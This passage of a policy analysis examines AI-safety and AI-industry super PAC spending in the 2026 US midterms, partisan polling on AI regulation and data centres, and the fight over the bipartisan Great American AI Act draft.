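The number is therefore probably between two and six. UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, reports that several of the network's Republicans lost and that the network did better with Democrats, so six is unlikely. Only Bores had lost by early July, so the other six defeats came later, when the national swing against Republicans mattered more. Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer, for example, ran in Texas, where Democrats won the elections for governor and senator.

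Public First and Leading the Future spent little to protect their nominees in November. HR NEWS (2026), citing The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Public First spent nothing on general elections until late October and had spent $1.1 million by October 26. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, less than a third of it in competitive races, and still had $34 million unspent.

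Leading the Future said that money had more effect in primaries, where it could make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. According to The Intercept, the industry held back once it saw how much voters disliked data centres and AI itself. Public First may have stayed out of general elections because it wants friends in both parties, and helping a Republican there means hurting a Democrat. But its Democratic committee did help to unseat a Republican in Colorado.

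### What voters of each party wanted

The table shows how supporters of the two parties answered seven questions in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures come from Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the May figures from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), and the August figures from Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). For October, the AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos figures from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the Georgia figures from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

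| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, early 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Fox News, 15–18 May | Regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Academic survey, August | Opposes data centres in own community | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |
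| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | There is a high risk that AI will cause human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Georgia likely voters, 7–15 October | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 points |

Most Republicans wanted more regulation in both polls that asked about it directly. The partisan gaps of 21 and 24 points were much smaller than the gap on global warming but larger than the 9-point gap Gallup found in 2025.

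The difference from Gallup may come partly from the wording. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, which people could answer without criticising anyone. Republicans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little were criticising their own party's administration. Georgia is also only one state. These polls are consistent with a gap that widened during 2026, but confirming that would require asking the same question at both dates.

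Fox, which found the smallest gap, asked what regulation should put first, not whether the government had done enough. Slightly more voters in that poll assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI to the technology industry than to the federal government. Republicans and Democrats may agree more about protecting people from AI than about who should do it.

Poll answers depend even more on wording when the question is about extinction. Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, asked more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio whether AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival. Between 54% and 60% of Republicans in each state agreed, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). In ABC's national poll, only 24% of Republicans said the risk was high. People can easily agree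 that AI could eventually pose a risk without fearing extinction, so the state figures do not show that most Republicans fear it.

But in the same poll, about three in five Republicans said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. The question applied to Public First's super PACs as well as Leading the Future's, since Anthropic's chief executive had given to one of Public First's.

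In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Republicans and most Democrats shared both aims. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. Public First's usual subjects of children, jobs and security fit these preferences fairly well.

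### Which party voters trusted

Voters can want the same rules and still think of AI as one party's issue. Pollsters asked several times which party would handle AI better. YouGov's December 2025 result is included for comparison. The NBC News figures come from Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), the Fox figures from Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, the New York Times/Siena result from Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026), and the October figures from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

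| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | 18% | 20% | 63% |
| NBC News, 27 February–3 March | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | – |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | – |
| Navigator, 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

In the Fox and *Times* polls, many more people chose a party than in the others, probably because these two put less emphasis on other answers. Their near ties may include many people with no real preference. A Republican pollster who worked on the NBC survey called the issue "up for grabs".

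Republicans led on AI by two points in the September poll, which is surprising because Democrats led on every other issue, including immigration and the economy. The Republican lead was within the margin of error, but the Democrats' general advantage had evidently not yet extended to AI. Opinion differed sharply by age, with Republicans 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

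Democrats had given voters little to judge them by on AI. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported in August that the party had only scattered proposals, usually from its left wing, which had not won over the rest of the party. Republicans had a clearer approach, which was to build AI quickly and beat China.

By early October, Navigator, a polling project aligned with Democrats, had the party nine points ahead. Its question compared Democrats with "Trump and Republicans", and naming Trump may have reduced support for Republicans, since 52% of respondents disapproved of his handling of AI. An AP-NORC poll from about the same time found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage.

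The Alliance for a Better Future, the social conservative group that wants strong AI rules, used Navigator's 32–23 result in a memo. The figure is accurate, but those two numbers alone leave out the 44% who trusted neither party or were unsure. That share was far larger than on immigration (20%) or jobs and the economy (26%). Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) had similarly found in August that people wanted lawmakers to rein in AI and trusted neither party to do it.

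The memo also cited a Politico figure showing that voters link the industry with Republicans over Democrats by 47% to 21%. This figure is harder to check because California Political Review's *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (2026), a repost of Politico's October findings, also puts Republicans ahead but gives no percentages. It reports that voters of all kinds assumed most leading technology executives were conservative, and that the largest group thought technology was the Republican Party's biggest financial backer.

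Voters who link the AI industry to Republicans don't necessarily trust Democrats to regulate it, but the link could lead to that trust. If voters think of AI companies as Republican, a Republican who regulates them will seem to be turning on his own side's donors, while a Democrat who does so will seem to be acting as Democrats normally do. Public First had worried that people would come to see AI safety as left-wing. By October, people had come to see AI companies as right-wing, which could make safety seem left-wing even if no Democrat talked about it.

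On election day, 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 65% of that group voted Democratic. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites an October YouGov/Economist poll that gave Democrats about 55% of the vote. If they won that share overall, they won only about 42% of voters who did not consider the issue a crucial or major factor. This wide gap is the clearest sign in any of these polls that the issue was becoming useful to one party. Yet about a fifth of all voters called AI and data centres important and did not vote Democratic. Most of them presumably voted Republican, and a Republican who wants AI rules could appeal to them.

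### What Republican politicians did

Byron Donalds is the best example of a Republican whom industry money did not win over. Leading the Future helped him win the race for governor of Florida, yet he supports state AI rules that its donors oppose. As governor he will be able to sign such rules into law, which no member of Congress can do.

Other Republicans moved towards regulation during the campaign, mostly on data centres. A candidate for governor of Alabama called fears about them "bullcrap" in July but was running on strict regulation by October, Mother Jones reports. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas courted data centres before ordering a pause on permits, according to *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues. He lost to a Democrat who wanted a longer pause. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican consultant who runs an AI safety group, said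 such changes might have been "too little, too late".

These conversions should count as only part of what Public First wanted. A politician can oppose a data centre because of noise, water or electricity bills and have no view on whether companies test their models for dangerous abilities. A Republican who has broken with the industry once may find it easier to do so again, but this has not been established.

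Trump opposed AI regulation, though not consistently. In June he issued an order seeking early government access to AI models for oversight, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September he brought the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House to sign a voluntary accord, and told reporters that the companies would "self-police". He had called warnings about AI a "hoax". A Republican legislator who wanted binding rules could cite the June order, but would still have been asking for more than Trump wanted.

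After the election some Republicans blamed this approach. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated "at all in places that it really needed to". Her criticism also applies to one of Public First's messages, since Defending Our Values PAC had promoted Pete Ricketts for keeping AI chips from China.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Such investigations need no Republican votes, so they may come sooner than legislation. If Democrats use most of them against Trump's donors, Republicans will have more reason to defend technology companies.

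### The Great American AI Act

The most serious attempt at a bipartisan law was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published in June. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters also supported it.

The draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained one of the most advanced models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counted as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Independent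 auditors with full access to each company's records, staff and systems would check every six months whether it was following its plan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. They would keep their general laws and their authority over models once they are in use. The audit and transparency requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

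Two industry associations supported the draft. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and several consumer groups opposed its limits on states. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The co-chairs included Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, for whom Public First had advertised that winter.

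Carson opposed the House draft as president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which is not part of the Public First network. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, he argued that states had protected families while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be "a generational mistake". Leicht writes that ARI's advertisements against Trahan left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and that one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

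Critics of the campaign saw this as a failure of the bipartisan strategy. Public First says it would accept preemption if Congress replaced state laws with stronger federal rules. The draft came close to doing that for the most advanced models, since Leicht says it adopted the most ambitious state rules and made them easier to enforce. It also had Republican sponsors, whom any federal law will need. Leicht doubts the draft would have passed anyway. He worries more that the next legislator who considers trading preemption for safety rules will remember the advertisements against Trahan.

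Carson's side can answer that states would have given up more under the draft than they got in return. For three years, no state could have responded to new dangers in how companies build models, even dangers the federal rules did not cover. The federal rules might then have lapsed just as states got their powers back. Waiting could also bring a better bill, because public concern was rising and Democrats expected to gain seats. They did gain seats, which supports Carson on this point, but Congress still has to find Republican votes and get past Trump's veto.

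Carson also had allies to keep. The coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025 included unions, child safety groups and conservatives who distrust technology companies, and Leicht thinks most of them would never trade state laws for rules on the most advanced models. If ARI had backed the draft, it might have broken up that alliance. The fight therefore set one bipartisan coalition against another. The larger one had shown that it could stop a bill, while the six members behind the draft were a much smaller group but, unlike the larger coalition, had agreed on what a federal law should contain.

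The tone of the advertisements is harder to defend than the decision to oppose the draft. ARI could have told voters that the safety rules were good but that the draft gave up too much to get them. Instead, it attacked Trahan, a Democrat who wanted binding rules for AI companies, over the deaths of children. That made the consequences of working with a Republican on AI much more personal.

### How much of this was the network's doing?

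Public First was a small part of the 2026 elections. It says it put more than $63 million into them, while Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. CBS News (2026) found most voters unhappy with Trump's tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the military action against Iran. Those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Republicans would probably have lost many seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

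Anger over data centres probably added to Republicans' losses, though by how much is unclear. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic differences. But a single survey cannot show whether people's opposition to data centres came before their choice of candidate. As in Lenz's research, people may have adopted the view of a candidate they already preferred.

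Mother Jones reported that between May and October, the Democratic share rose from 54% to 61% among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53% to 55% nationally. People living that close are probably a small part of a national sample, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, it is consistent with the idea that the data centres themselves moved some votes.

Others think the effect was small. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders — tech won the midterms* (2026), a conservative opinion article, cites Adam Kovacevich's observation that AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues in a New York Times/Siena survey. He also found that Democrats running for governor did better if they had not supported data centre bans. Those who had not supported bans may have been running in easier states, so this does not prove that supporting a ban lost votes. The low ranking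 is compatible with NBC's 56%, because a voter can call several issues a major factor and still put the economy first.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted Republican. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction, according to Talking Points Memo. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes, however, that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Republicans can vote against a data centre on a ballot measure without voting for a Democrat, so these results may reflect what Republicans want better than the congressional elections do.

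Public First did little to cause this anger. Its Republican committee took no position on data centres, and few of its known advertisements tried to change anyone's mind about AI.

Trump may have moved Republican opinion more than either AI network. In September, 47% of Republicans in Navigator's polls viewed AI favourably and 48% unfavourably. By early October, after Trump's meeting with the companies, 54% viewed it favourably and 39% unfavourably. Opinion among all Americans also improved, but by less. Zaller would expect Republicans to follow a cue from their president. But the shift only returned them to roughly where they had been in December 2025, and people who like AI may still want it regulated.

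The network's effect is easiest to look for among politicians, but it is uncertain even in Donalds's case. Public First Action advertised for him in July as a Republican who already backed guardrails, so the advertisements probably didn't give him that view. They may have made it easier for him to keep it while Leading the Future was also spending money on him. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor he will succeed, had voiced serious concern about AI before Public First existed, and Donalds might have taken the same position without anyone's help.

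Voters may also have helped protect officials who back AI safeguards, as Public First aims to do. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said after the election that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than they feared pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. If he is right, Democrats need Carson's protection less than they did in 2025. An outside group's money could matter more to Republicans who support binding rules, because Trump may oppose them in their primaries.
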